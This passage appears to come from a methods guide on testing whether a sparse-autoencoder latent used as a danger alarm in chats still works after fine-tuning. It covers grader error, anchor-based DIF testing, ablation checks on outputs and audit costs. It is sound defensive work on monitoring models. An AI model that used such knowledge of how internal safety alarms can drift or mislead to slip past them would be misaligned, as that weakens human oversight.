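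A company that doesn't know which latents matter can scan them all on one set of texts and test a shortlist on another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its texts to train dictionaries, 20% to select latents and 20% to test them. Simple rankings produced poor shortlists. Ranking by firing frequency put latents that were always on near the top. The twelve latents ranked "most selective" responded mainly to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too rarely to test.

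### When the graders are wrong

Both models read the same chats, so a wrong grade affects both counts. Suppose four chats graded "absent" are really poison requests, and the latent fires on them in both models. The true number of false alarms then rose from 0 to 16, not from 4 to 20. Errors like this usually make the models look more alike than they are.

Grading errors can also create a false difference. The tuned model's 16 extra firings might be on subtle dangerous requests that the graders missed. New graders who don't know the results should therefore regrade the chats on which the models disagree. They should also regrade a random sample of the others, because correcting only the disagreements would bias the comparison.

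A language model can grade thousands of chats cheaply, and people can grade a subset to correct for its errors. Zhang and Ma tried such a correction on questionnaire answers. It largely removed the differences in average trait scores but barely improved how well answers to individual questions tracked those of real people. Researchers can probably trust the correction more for a firing rate than for a single chat. The grading model should be unrelated to the model being tested, or the two may make the same mistakes.

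### Step 5: Choose anchors, then repeat with others

If the feature is used as an alarm, the human grades serve as the anchor. Claiming that the tuned model represents danger more often than the original did requires anchors inside the model instead.

The company could choose ten other latents or probes as anchors, all of which recur across seeds and have simple, well-tested labels. It would then group the readings by how many anchors fire and compare the models only at equal counts. The same chat can have different counts in the two models, so McNemar's test no longer works, but resampling whole chats still does.

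If an anchor has DIF, the company should drop it and sort the readings again. Zwick found that this refinement helps when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can hide real DIF when the two directions are balanced. She recommends it when the pattern is unknown. *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure* (Socha, DeMars and colleagues, 2015) also recommends refinement whenever feasible, along with matching on exact scores instead of broad score ranges.

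The company should then repeat the whole comparison with a different set of anchors. If the odds ratio is 1.1 with one set and 2.3 with the other, the result depends on the choice of anchors, and the company should report both ratios.

Sometimes no suitable anchor exists. Safety training might make a model represent possible danger more strongly in almost every chat. Anchors related to safety would then rise along with the latent, and the comparison would show no DIF. Anchors about sport or grammar might not change, but they are poor measures of how much danger the model represents. More data won't solve this problem. The company can still report how the latent responds to graded texts and compare chats within the tuned model. It should either drop the claim that the model represents danger more often than before or report the full range of results under different anchors.

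### Step 6: Test the effect on the output

How a latent activates doesn't determine what it does to the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that their activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. When removing a latent had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect 91 to 97% of the time, compared with 17 to 35% for a probe. Gradients need only one backward pass per prompt, so they are a quick way to choose which latents to test.

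The company then removes the latent in both models on the same prompts. It also removes random latents with similar firing rates and the latent's match in a base dictionary trained from another seed. If one match doesn't have the same effect, a small group of latents might. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* builds a group of up to eight latents one at a time, each time adding the latent that brings the group's contribution closest to the original latent's.

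Whether the latent's effect appears to change after fine-tuning can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose removing the latent lowers the refusal rate from 60% to 48% in the base model and from 90% to 85% in the tuned model. In percentage points, the effect shrinks from 12 to 5. In log odds, which give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, it barely changes, from 0.49 to 0.46.

The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a small image classifier with simplified versions of it by swapping some internal values between images. One simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The company should therefore fix both the scale and the strength in step 1.

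A changed effect doesn't prove the label wrong, but it does mean that the company can't assume that steering works as before.

### Step 7: Report which comparisons the results support

| Result | What the company can claim |
|---|---|
| Only a fully refitted dictionary fits | What each model's features are, described separately |
| The old decoder directions fit with a new encoder | The model still uses most of the old directions, but old alarms need retesting |
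| The latent still separates strong from harmless chats, but its firing rates have shifted | The alarm may work with a new threshold, but its old and new rates aren't comparable |
| Firing rates are equivalent at every level | A change in the alarm rate reflects a change in the chats |
| The effect on the output is equivalent | Steering with the old direction should work about as well as before |

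In the example, the company can say that the latent still catches about 85% of clear requests, but it can't conclude from the more frequent alarms that dangerous chemistry has become more common. It could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then have to use new chats to check that the latent still catches enough clear requests.

### What it would cost

Grading is probably most of the work in testing a single latent. If two people each spend a minute on every chat, 600 chats take 20 hours of work. Showing that false alarms have risen by less than two percentage points might take 2,000 harmless chats instead of 200, which brings the total to 80 hours. Running the chats through both models takes very little work by comparison.

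Grading 600 chats by hand for each of 16,384 latents would take one person about 164,000 hours, so a full audit has to rely on automatic screening and a shortlist. The ladder adds 18 refits if the company refits three rungs for each of two models with three seeds, although refits that change only the thresholds and offsets take little compute. The choice of confidence interval can also reduce the number of runs an output test needs. Asiaee needed 1,875 runs of GPT-2 to confirm one claim with a simple confidence interval, but only 102 with an interval based on betting.

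A company with one alarm and a small budget could skip the ladder and the anchors. It would still need the written limits, the graded chats and a separate firing rate for each level.
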